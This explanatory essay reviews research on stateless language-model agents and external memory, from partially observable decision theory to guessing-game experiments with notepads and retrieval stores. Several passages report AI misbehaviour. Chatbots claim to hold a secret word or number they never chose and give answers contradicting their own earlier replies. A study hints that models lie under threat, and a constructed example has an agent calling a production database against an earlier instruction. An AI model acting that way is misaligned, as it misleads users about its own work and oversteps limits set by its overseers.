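# Why stateless language-model agents need external memory: keeping state consistent over long tasks

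## What it means for a model to be stateless, and the argument for external memory

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that normally don't change while the model is in use.

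An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which ordinary software turns the situation in some environment (a website, a file system, a game) into text and passes it to the model. The model's reply names an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The software carries out the action, turns the result into text and calls the model again. Each pass through the loop is a step, and the ordered record of observations and actions is the trajectory. The harness is the software that assembles the inputs, runs the tools and stores data.

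In a long task, an agent's *state* is the information from earlier steps that should affect its next action. For an agent repairing a program, this includes which files it has read, which fixes failed and what it told the user it would do. The model keeps none of this from one call to the next. It receives only the text that the harness sends, and the context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Many researchers conclude that an agent needs external memory, meaning information that sits outside the model's weights and that the harness puts back into a later input. The strength of that conclusion depends on what "stateless" means and what counts as memory.

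### Frozen and stateless

It is easy to confuse a frozen model with a stateless one. A deployed model is *frozen* if its weights do not change while it is in use, and *stateless* if its output depends only on the input to the current call.

A frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed, can still carry state from one input to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design, does this by updating an internal vector with every input. *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts it with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer has a working memory during a call, but nothing from that call is available in the next one unless the harness loads the history again. Retraining can also carry information forward in the weights. Sumers and colleagues describe XTX, a system that periodically retrains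 a small language model on an agent's best trajectories so that earlier experience reaches later calls. Most agents use neither method, because their model is frozen and the harness passes it only text.

A stateless model can give different replies to the same input, because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) therefore lists statelessness and randomness as separate properties. Together, they can make an agent inconsistent. If an agent chooses between two equally good designs for a program and its choice leaves no trace in the text, the next call starts from the same probabilities, and the agent may well pick the other design.

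A chat with a stateless model seems continuous because the harness resends the transcript at each turn. The first input contains the developer's instructions and the user's first message. The second contains those, the model's first reply and the user's second message, and the input keeps growing in this way. The model receives its own earlier replies as text, like everything else in the input. If someone edits a reply before the harness resends it, the model has no other record to check it against. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the model itself remains stateless, and that any apparent persistence depends on how somebody curates, summarises or appends its earlier outputs.

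Providers often store some of a model's intermediate results between calls, but the model is still stateless because these results can be recomputed from the text. While a transformer processes text, it computes two vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to take in information from earlier ones. The stored vectors are called a KV cache. Because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, the software can reuse them when a new input begins with the same text as the last one, and process only the new part. Deleting the cache makes the next reply slower and more expensive, but apart from rounding errors it doesn't change the model's output probabilities.

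The cache can stand in for the text, however. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes the cache as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only if a system stores it and reuses it across sessions. *KV-Fold* (2026) describes splitting a long text into chunks and running an already trained transformer on one chunk at a time, giving each pass the cache accumulated from earlier passes. Earlier chunks no longer appear in the input, so the model can access them only through the cache. A model run this way keeps state from one pass to the next, even though its weights are frozen.

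### The argument

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory mechanisms for agents, describe an agent's choice of action with a formula:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

At step t, the agent samples its action aₜ from the policy π, the language model with fixed weights. The action probabilities depend on the standing instruction I, the current observation oₜ and the retrieved memory mₜ. M contains all the stored information, and *Retrieve* selects the part relevant to the current observation.

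The formula has no separate term for the trajectory, so anything from an earlier step that the current observation does not show can affect the action only through mₜ. Retrieval also depends on oₜ, so a record is useful only if the current observation leads to its retrieval. The formula does not cover how records are added to M, so *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) adds a second equation, in which an update function computes the next memory from the old memory, the latest input, the action, the feedback from the environment and any reward. According to Du, a good update function not only appends records but also summarises them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes records. Since the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory, and memory affects its next decisions, one bad entry can harm its decisions for many steps.

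Luo and colleagues make their case for memory in a few sentences. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. A stateless model has no internal mechanism that anchors its state.
2. In tasks with many steps, agents therefore explore the same ground repeatedly, accumulate errors and lose the thread of their reasoning.
3. Memory modules preserve the intermediate state of the reasoning, which makes the reasoning coherent.
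4. Memory modules keep the agent's beliefs in line with the outside world, which prevents decisions based on false beliefs.
5. Memory modules turn past interactions into lasting traits, which gives the agent a stable persona, that is, a consistent set of commitments and manners.

The conclusion is that agents need external memory to stay consistent over long tasks. Du illustrates the second premise with a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it rediscovers the directory layout every Monday, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

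In their survey, Luo and colleagues assert these links without testing them. They give no source for the sentence that lists the three symptoms, and they support each of the three remedies with two or three references and no numbers. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the survey is qualitative and compares no performance figures. At least one reference is only loosely relevant. For coherent reasoning they cite Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model generates and evaluates several branching lines of reasoning before it commits to one. Tree of Thoughts has no long-term memory, according to a table in which Sumers and colleagues sort well-known agents by their components. The method may well make reasoning more coherent, but it is weak evidence that a memory module does.

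The second premise also doesn't follow from the first alone. Luo and colleagues grant that language models are coherent within the context window. If the harness could always resend the entire trajectory, and the model made full use of it, the only drawback of statelessness would be extra computation. The symptoms appear only if the text that reaches the model is incomplete or the model uses it badly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explicitly traces what it calls the "continuity problem" to the combination of a finite context window and weak or absent memory between sessions. The argument's strength may change over time because, although the first premise is a fact about how people build and run these models, the second depends on the size of the window and how well models use what is in it, which both change with each generation.

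### What an agent loses without memory

The theory behind the argument predates language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. In the field's standard setting, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the complete state of its environment at every step. "State" here strictly means everything about the present needed to predict the future, so that knowing the past would not improve the prediction. In a *partially observable* process, the agent receives an observation that may fit several different states.

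In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied policies that choose actions from the present observation alone, as though it were the state. They called these policies memoryless and showed that confusing just two states can reduce the agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

Their proof uses an environment with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a payoff R and moves the agent to the second state. In the second, B earns R and moves the agent back. The wrong action costs R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule has to choose the same action every time, since it always sees the same thing. At best it earns R once and then loses R at every later step.

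If R is 1 and each step's payoff counts for a tenth less than the one before, an agent that sees the state collects a total of 10, while the best fixed rule collects −8. Tossing a coin at every step averages 0, which is better than the fixed rule but still well short of 10. The loss grows in proportion to R, so it has no upper limit. Strictly alternating between A and B collects at least 8 from either starting point, but Singh and colleagues point out that this is no longer memoryless, because the agent has to keep track of time. Remembering a single bit, whether the last action was A or B, is therefore enough to recover most of the loss. A language-model agent faces the same situation on, say, a web form that looks the same before and after submission.

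That bit can be stored outside the agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied agents with a memoryless policy that could set and clear external bits and receive them as part of the next observation. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally. Their example is a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot observe whether it is carrying anything, so the track looks the same on both trips. One external bit solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, and it drives right while the bit is on and left while it is off. A present-day agent with notes has the same design, with text in place of the bits and a frozen language model in place of the policy.

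Peshkin and colleagues compared two designs for external memory, and the choice between them also applies to language-model agents. In the first, changing a bit is a separate action, so every write takes a step. In the second, the agent sets the memory in parallel with each ordinary action, so writing takes no extra time, but L bits multiply the number of possible actions by 2^L. A language-model agent that calls a tool to save a note follows the first design.

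Whether a task needs memory depends on how much of the relevant past is still visible in the present, so the argument above does not show that any particular task needs it. Peshkin and colleagues remark that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable environments. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy's memory length as the number of recent steps its actions actually depend on, and estimates the length required for a range of published tasks. The estimate was very few steps, sometimes only two, for one standard set of robot-control tasks with hidden velocities or positions, and the full length of the task for others.

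### The corridor

The simplest task that requires memory is the T-maze. In the version described in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the agent starts at one end of a hallway, where it receives a cue indicating whether the reward is up or down at the far end. Its observations no longer contain the cue once it leaves the first square, so it has to remember the cue to choose the correct turn at the junction.

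An agent with no memory can only guess, so it succeeds half the time. In the version that Ni and colleagues built, the best policy that sees only the present observation has an expected return of 0.5, against 1.0 for the optimal policy. One stored bit is enough to succeed every time, however long the corridor. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent with R possible cues needs log₂ R bits through the corridor and none after the junction. In experiments with two cues, the trained networks that succeeded carried between 1 and 1.5 bits along the corridor, most of them exactly 1, and none after they had turned.

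Suppose the agent can now see its last k observations, roughly as it would if a harness kept recent turns and dropped older ones. If the junction is L moves beyond the cue, then at the junction the cue is the oldest of the last L + 1 observations, so the window contains it only if L is smaller than k. Lengthening the corridor from k − 1 moves to k therefore cuts the success rate from 100 percent to 50 percent. The agent's behaviour in the corridor does not show that the cue has been lost, because walking down the corridor does not require it.

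This limit applies when the window holds only observations. An agent that can also write to its window can copy the cue forward every few steps, so a short window is enough for a corridor of any length, as long as the agent never skips a copy or makes a mistake in one.

The differences grow quickly with the number of junctions. Suppose the first observation contains n independent cues, one for each of n later junctions, and a run succeeds only if every turn is right.

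| What the agent carries | One junction | n junctions, all cues at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | (1/2)ⁿ |
| One bit | 1 | (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ |
| n bits | 1 | 1 |
| The last k observations | 1 if L < k, otherwise 1/2 | (1/2)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where j junctions lie fewer than k moves from the start |

With ten junctions, an agent without memory completes about one run in a thousand. Even a slightly unreliable memory makes most runs fail when there are enough junctions. If an agent recovers each cue 98 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, it turns correctly at 99 percent of the junctions, but it gets through a hundred of them without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

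How much memory a task needs depends on when the cues arrive as well as on the number of junctions. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces an endless T-maze in which each corridor starts with a new cue that replaces the last one. A single bit of memory is enough for any number of junctions, as long as the agent overwrites it each time. An agent that keeps the first cue will take wrong turns from then on. In the experiments, classic recurrent networks rewrote their memory more reliably than newer designs with structured memory, which succeeded only under narrow conditions. Transformer-based agents often failed at anything beyond simple retention. The ranking is weak evidence about language models, because these were small networks trained for the task, but the results show that a more elaborate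 memory can be worse at discarding old information.

### Three ways to lose state

The corridor agent loses its cue because the cue drops out of its window. A language-model agent can also lose state in other ways, which require different fixes.

**Unrecorded state** is information that the model computed but never wrote as text. The model may have chosen a plan or ruled out an explanation while producing a reply that mentions only the next action. A theorem about the game of Hangman concerns this case, since a player has to keep a secret word without showing it. No store can retrieve state that was never written down, so the agent has to record more.

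**Dropped state** is information that was once in the text but is missing from the present input. Sliding windows lose it, and so does *compaction*, which replaces a long trajectory with a shorter summary. Du gives the example of an instruction from the first day of a project never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives the first summary but is gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database. (The example is constructed, but Du says it mirrors reported problems with deployed assistants.) A failed retrieval has the same effect. When a user asks "Why did that crash?", the text most similar to the question is unlikely to be the crash log from two sessions ago. The same problem arises in the corridor, where the junction looks nothing like the cue, so a search by similarity to the present observation could easily miss the one record that matters.

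**Ignored state** is in the input but has no effect. Du attributes this partly to attentional dilution, in which a model uses any single piece of text less reliably as the input grows, especially pieces in the middle. Ni and colleagues saw something comparable in their trained agents. Their LSTM and transformer agents both received the whole sequence of observations, including the cue. The transformers solved corridors that required a memory of 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250 and did worse there than the best memoryless policy. A store may help with ignored state if it lets the harness send a shorter and better chosen input, but it may also worsen the problem by adding text.

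An agent can appear to forget for three reasons, which a log of every input the harness sent can distinguish. If the information is in the input for the step that went wrong, the model failed to use it. If it appears only in earlier observations or replies, the harness dropped it. If it appears nowhere, nobody recorded it. A memory module mainly addresses dropped information, so evidence that agents forget does not by itself show that they need one.

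### The wide and the narrow sense of external memory

In the wide sense, external memory is any text that the harness carries forward from earlier steps, such as a resent transcript, a summary, or a list of notes at the top of the input. This includes what Sumers and colleagues call working memory, a data structure that persists across calls and from which the harness builds each input. In the narrow sense, external memory is a separate store with its own rules for writing and reading, such as a database that the agent queries or a collection of records that software searches by similarity.

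In its wide sense, the argument of Luo and colleagues is nearly true by definition, and an experiment could hardly refute it. A stateless model's output depends only on its present input, so an earlier event can change the next action only by changing that input. Either the present observation still shows the event, or the harness has carried text forward. The only open question is where the environment ends and memory begins. An agent that edits a file and rereads it later is both observing its environment and using the file as memory. Peshkin and colleagues compare their external bits to a grocery list, or to a book left by the door so that its owner will take it to work.

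In the narrow sense, the argument is an empirical claim that can be disputed. Du claims that any agent that will run for more than a handful of sessions should have, in addition to the text in its context, an external store that preserves the raw records in full. That could be wrong for a given task. The context window may be long enough to hold the whole trajectory, or a good summary may be enough. The store may also do harm. Luo and colleagues themselves report that irrelevant or outdated memories can disrupt an agent's reasoning and that letting a memory grow without limit lowers performance.

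Luo and colleagues use both senses. They define an agent's memory as an "externalized repository", which suggests a store, but they also count a stream of recent tokens that drops the oldest first, and techniques that only lengthen the context window. Their first premise, that the model has no internal anchor, supports external memory only in the wide sense. A case for a dedicated store has to rest on the premises about reasoning, beliefs and persona. Testing each of these premises means running the same model on the same task with and without the store, and giving the version without it as much of the trajectory as its context window can hold.

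## Number guessing and Hangman: whether a model keeps a choice it has not written down

Guessing games are a clean test of the premise that a stateless model cannot hold *latent state*, meaning information kept internally from one turn to the next. In these games, the model must choose a secret and not write it down. A whole game fits easily into the context window, so the harness has no reason to drop anything, and only the secret can be lost. If models could retain such a secret, agents would have less need to record their decisions.

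### Adding up the yeses

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a number game on 17 models, all now old, including versions of GPT-4o, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. The transcript continues with a reply confirming that the assistant has thought of one, and the user then asks whether it is a particular number, such as 4. Huang and colleagues asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a fresh conversation.

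If the model has chosen a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. Suppose it chooses the number x with probability P(x) before the question arrives. It says yes to "Is it 4?" exactly when x is 4, so the probability of a yes to that question is P(4). The ten probabilities add up to P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10), which equals 1 because the model chose exactly one number, even if it strongly prefers some numbers.

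Seven of the 17 models never answered yes to any number, so their sum was 0, and another four had sums of 0.05 or less. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Three models came fairly close to 1: LLaMA 3.1 8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085 and LLaMA 3.1 405B with 1.195. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models don't use a chosen number at all. Any particular guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely continuation whichever number the user names.

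A sum far from 1 is evidence that the model has not stored a choice, or at least that it does not report one accurately. A sum near 1 is only weak evidence of a stored choice, because a program that answered yes to each question at random one time in ten would also score 1 without ever having a number. The GPT-4o version that scored 1.085 with ten numbers scored 2.18 with three, 0.92 with seven and 0.08 with twenty, so its result at ten looks like a coincidence.

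Statelessness also leads to a much stricter prediction than the one about the sum. All 2,000 of a model's conversations about the numbers 1 to 10 are identical up to the final question, so the internal values the model computes up to that point are identical too. If it had settled on a number by then, the number would be the same in every conversation, and the model would always answer yes to that number and never to the other nine. The August version of GPT-4o instead answered yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. It favored 7, as people also tend to, but whether it answered yes in a given conversation depended on the random sampling of the answer.

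### Drawn choices and computed choices

Forking a conversation, which means copying it and continuing the copies differently, shows the same thing without statistics. A post on the forum LessWrong, *there is no one there a simple experiment to convince*, describes such a test on a Mistral model and Claude Opus 4.6. The experimenter set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token, and asked the model to choose a number from 1 to 100. In one copy, Mistral then answered that its number was greater than fifty. In the other, where the first question was reversed, it answered that the number was fifty or less. Claude gave a similar result.

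The post presents this as evidence about consciousness, but a commenter gives a more useful explanation. Randomness enters a language model only when the software picks a token. If a model writes that it has chosen a number without stating it, it has not drawn one at random. It could still have a number, but only one computed deterministically from the text.

This difference also matters for agents. A *drawn* choice depends on a random pick and exists only as a token, so it is lost if that token is missing from the next input. The model can reach a *computed* choice again in every call without remembering it, because the choice follows from the text. An agent that picks between two equally good designs is making a drawn choice, but if one design is clearly better, the agent will probably select it again in a later call.

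Models do make some choices before writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model writing rhyming couplets represented the planned rhyme word internally before writing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) singles out this work because Lindsey and colleagues also altered the representation. This changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it, so the plan was shaping the text. This kind of planning may be uncommon in smaller models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested for it with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active plan at the line break, just before the line it concerns.

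These plans each cover a line of verse within a single reply. The model computes them from the text so far, so a later call could rebuild them from the same text, but they cannot preserve a random draw that produced no token. They also aren't evidence that a model will rebuild the same choice after more text is added, and in guessing games it usually doesn't.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave models ten numbers, told them to select one secretly and let another model ask yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they asked in a copy of the conversation which number the model had selected. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns and DeepSeek-V3.1's on 38 percent. GPT-4o's rate fell to 23 percent when everyday entities replaced the numbers. Fine-tuning a Qwen model to keep its answers close to its first one cut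 its rate from 37 to 14 percent, but 95 percent of the dialogues still contained at least one change. Training can evidently make a model more likely to recompute the same choice, but this attempt was far from making it do so reliably.

Luo, Xu and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may have had no such belief in the first place. A question about an earlier choice adds new text, so the answer shows what the model favours after processing the question, which may differ from what it favoured before.

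Shkolnikov tested the objection on two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers spread across the ten options and changed from probe to probe, much as Luo, Xu and colleagues had found. When the hidden instructions named the secret option, the models put about 99.9 percent of their answer probability on it, and the drift almost disappeared. In a third condition, the software sampled a choice from the model and wrote it into the transcript, and the model's later answers followed that choice in about 99 percent of the copies. Both models could therefore keep a choice almost perfectly once it was in the text, and they seemed to forget in the first condition because there was no choice to remember.

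In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), three models played a version of Twenty Questions that required them to name their selected object in a separate field of every reply. The experiment forked each game to ask about every remaining object. Without a threat in the instructions, no model ever denied all the candidates. This result is consistent with the findings above because the choice was in the transcript from the first turn.

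### When the model has the state and still fails

A model must apply its choice correctly as well as keep it, and the second game in Huang and colleagues shows how much can go wrong when it applies the choice. The model thinks of an object, and the user asks up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant or longer than a guitar. The game ends early if no object could satisfy all the answers, for example if the model has said its object is both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. Each version of the game ran 200 times.

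| Model and help given | Mean number of questions before a contradiction | Games with no contradiction in 250 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, with rankings of the objects | 55.3 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, with its object named at every question | 68.3 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, with both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

When the object was named at every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79 percent of games, and on average it did so slightly sooner than without the help. Adding the rankings reduced failures only to 72.5 percent. Huang and colleagues read the results as confirmation that the main bottleneck is keeping the object in mind. But a model that is given the object at every question has no latent state to keep, so the results are at least as much evidence of another problem.

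If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the risk of a contradiction is the same at every question, GPT-4o's pass rates correspond to a risk of about 0.8 percent per question without help and 0.5 percent when it is given both the state and the rankings. This help removed little more than a third of the risk. The rest presumably comes from errors in comparing objects. The rankings can't prevent all of these errors, because each of the 60 objects appears in only one of the five lists (volume, length, weight, density and hardness). A model told that its object is a cat, for example, must still work out whether a cat is denser than ice.

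The third game is based on a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and repeat them in order, which makes a row of eight in which the fourth and eighth are equal. Moving some numbers from the front to the end keeps that pattern. The model then moves the first three numbers into the middle, so the fourth number becomes first and its duplicate stays last. It sets the first number aside and goes through several more rounds of moving and removing numbers, which Huang and colleagues arranged so that the duplicate is always the one left. At the end, the user asks for the last remaining number and the number set aside. The model succeeds if they match.

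Without written reasoning, nine of the eleven models with a score succeeded in fewer than 6 percent of 150 trials. The other two, LLaMA 3.1 8B and 405B, succeeded in 13 and 26 percent. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4 successes to 48, and the ordinary models scored between 3 and 33 percent. Models trained to write long reasoning traces did better, but their results varied widely: o4-mini succeeded in 36 percent of trials, o3-mini in 97 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

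Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, because the reasoning trace serves as a scratchpad for numbers that the model cannot track without writing them down. That seems right, but the success is weak evidence that the model carries state across turns. The assistant's earlier replies appear to be fixed text, so a reasoning model can invent the four numbers and work through the whole routine while preparing its last reply. A model could also pass every time by giving the same number in answer to both questions, without having chosen or moved anything.

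### The Hangman theorem

In November 2025, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues asked three commercial chatbots to think of a secret word and print a blank for each letter (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026). Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning, chose GALAXY and printed six blanks. They then asked whether the word contained an A. The new summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. GALAXY had been in a reasoning trace that was no longer in the input. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played as if they had chosen a word, and all three chatbots admitted that they had no stored word only when pressed.

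Baldelli and colleagues proved a theorem about this failure in what they call private state interactive tasks. In such a task, the agent chooses a secret s from a set D, such as the words in a dictionary. At each turn t, the user sends a message xₜ, and a fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) determines the one correct reply from the secret, the public conversation so far (Hₜ₋₁) and the new message. In Hangman, the agent must tell the user whether the guessed letter is in the word and, if so, where.

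A *public-only* agent is one whose reply depends on nothing but the public conversation and the new message, plus chance:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

An agent is *consistent* if a single secret in D makes all its replies correct. It preserves *secrecy* if at least one other candidate also fits the public conversation at every point before the rules of the game determine the secret. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

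1. Suppose the agent has preserved secrecy, so that at least two words still fit the conversation. In a game of three-letter words, say the board shows C, A and a blank, and both CAT and CAR are possible.
2. The user can then send a message to which the two words require different replies. Here the letter T will do.
3. If the secret is CAT, consistency requires the agent to fill in the T. If it is CAR, consistency requires it to say that there is no T.
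4. The public conversation is the same in both cases. A public-only agent has no other input, so its reply has the same probabilities in both.
5. One set of probabilities cannot give certainty to two different replies. The agent must therefore be wrong, at least some of the time, for at least one of the two words.

Random replies don't help, because the probabilities would still be the same whichever word was the secret.

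### Hosts that need no memory

The theorem needs an assumption that it does not state. A program could always play the word PLANET and answer every guess correctly. It would be public-only, because its replies depend only on the public conversation, and consistent, because they all fit one secret. It would also satisfy the definition of secrecy, because many other six-letter words fit the board early in the game. The proof fails for this program at step 3, because the case in which the secret is another word never arises.

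A host could also compute its word from the opening message, for instance by converting the letters to a number and looking up that entry in a dictionary. The word would vary from game to game, and the host could recompute it at every turn. A secret can even be stored in the model's weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to give hints about one fixed word, such as "gold", without revealing it. None of these hosts carries anything from one call to the next. Their secrets are weak because anyone who knows the habit or the formula can win at once.

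The proof shows that a public-only agent cannot be right about a secret that varies independently of the public text. This covers every drawn choice that nobody recorded, as well as any secret from outside, such as a card dealt face down or a client's lowest acceptable price, that the agent saw once but the harness left out of later prompts.

The secrecy condition seldom matters for an ordinary agent. A coding agent that has decided on a design can say so in its reply, which the harness will send back with the rest of the transcript. The theorem is a reason to write decisions down, but not to prefer a separate store over the transcript unless the user must not see the decision or the transcript has become too long to resend.

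A host can also play without a secret number by a method that does not rely on habit. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) analyses Bulls and Cows, in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. A host with no number could avoid ever contradicting itself by drawing, at each turn, a random number that fits all its earlier answers and replying as though that were the secret. In simulations, a player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. A game without contradictions therefore does not prove that the host ever had a number.

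However, the method is hard to carry out because the host must check every earlier answer before each reply. A simulated host that checked correctly on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games. One that ignored the history contradicted itself in 79 percent of games by the fifth turn.

Kocakir and Ugurdag then played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. At the start of each game it said it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns in all five. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end of each game, ChatGPT said in one that it had forgotten. In each of the other four, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers.

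Five games on one account, on one day and in one language (Turkish), are a small sample, and no comparison game included the number in the input. Scoring a guess means comparing all five digits, which is easy to get wrong, so the model might have contradicted itself in some cases even if it had been given a number. Still, the games show that a widely used product of late 2026 could not host a simple guessing game, and Shkolnikov's controlled comparison makes the missing number a likely cause.

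### Hangman with a notepad

To find out which kinds of memory help, Baldelli and colleagues tested whether an agent hosting Hangman keeps to one secret word. After four turns, the software copies the conversation. In one copy, it asks the host to reveal the secret. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular word, either the revealed word or another that fits the board equally well. The host passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to all the others, and has not given the secret away earlier. A host without a fixed secret will usually fail, because if it picks a new word at every turn, it is likely to pick different words in different copies.

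The agents played Hangman and a medical game in which the model acts as a patient with a hidden condition and answers questions about symptoms. They ran on four reasoning models with publicly available weights and played 50 games for each combination. The plain agent received the public conversation but none of its earlier reasoning. Four others each added a published memory system that extracts or summarises records from the conversation and retrieves the relevant ones. Another kept all its reasoning traces. The remaining agents had a private notepad, a short text that the harness inserted into every input and hid from the user. Some chose when to write to it, and others updated it in a fixed step after each reply. The table gives the percentage of games passed. Its notepad results are for the simplest way of writing, which replaces the whole text each time.

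| Game and model | Public conversation only | Mem0 | A-Mem | LightMem | MemoryOS | All reasoning kept | Notepad, model decides when to write | Notepad, fixed update step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
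| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 32 | 38 | 2 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 6 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

In Hangman, the plain models passed at most 12 percent of games and the four retrieval systems at most 14 percent, while the notepad with a fixed update step passed between 76 and 100 percent. Keeping all the reasoning worked about as well but took up roughly ten times as much space as the notepad, which usually held fewer than 100 tokens.

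The results of the medical game are less clear. Qwen3 32B did badly with every kind of memory, including its own complete reasoning. Without a notepad, it often revealed the hidden condition in its public replies, which is a failure of secrecy rather than memory. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26 percent of games with no memory and 50 percent with Mem0. It may have passed some of these games by choosing the same condition each time. Baldelli and colleagues counted the secrets that models revealed and found that GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis as its condition and "planet" as its Hangman word. A model that chooses sarcoidosis in every copy of the conversation passes the test without remembering anything, much like the program that always plays PLANET.

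### Retrieving a record and keeping a state

The retrieval systems failed in Hangman because they never stored the secret word. Baldelli and colleagues printed what each memory contained just before the test. Mem0 held notes that the user wanted to play Hangman, had asked for six lives and guessed the letters H, B and I. A-Mem held the user's guesses and the rules of the game, and MemoryOS held recent exchanges. By contrast, one of the notepads contained "Secret word:" followed by "planet", along with the remaining lives and the current pattern of blanks.

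A Hangman host needs to remember the word it chose, but that choice appears only in its private reasoning, and the retrieval systems record only what the participants say. Better search could not have found the word because it was never stored. Search was also fairly easy here, since the games were only four turns old and each system retrieved between seven and ten records at a time.

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieving text by its meaning is different from maintaining a state. Their experiment supports this for the four systems as they set them up, but it changes two things at once. The notepad's fixed update step had access to the model's private reasoning, and the notepad's text went into every later input, whatever the user asked. A retrieval store that also recorded the private reasoning might have done well in such short games. In longer games, a similarity search could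 still miss the note of the secret word, just as it could miss the cue in the corridor.

The timing of notepad updates mattered almost as much as their content. Baldelli and colleagues compared a fixed update step with letting the model decide when to update. They tested three ways of editing the notepad on each of the four models and both games, and the fixed step did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3 32B in Hangman, which scored 12 percent when it decided for itself and 92 percent with the fixed step.

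Baldelli and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of reasoning and choosing tools at the same time. Another, simpler explanation is that the model picks its word in the reasoning for its first reply, which is gone by the next call, so the word is lost unless the model saves it immediately. The fixed step makes a separate model call after every reply, with the latest reasoning still in its input and nothing to do except update the notes. This resembles the design in which Peshkin and colleagues' agents set their memory bits alongside every ordinary action, so they never have to choose between writing and acting. Some of the fixed step's advantage may come from the additional computation in the extra call.

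How the model edited its notepad also affected the results. With a fixed step, the smallest model passed 76 percent of Hangman games when it rewrote the whole notepad, which held only a few lines, and 30 percent when it had to make precise edits in a special format.

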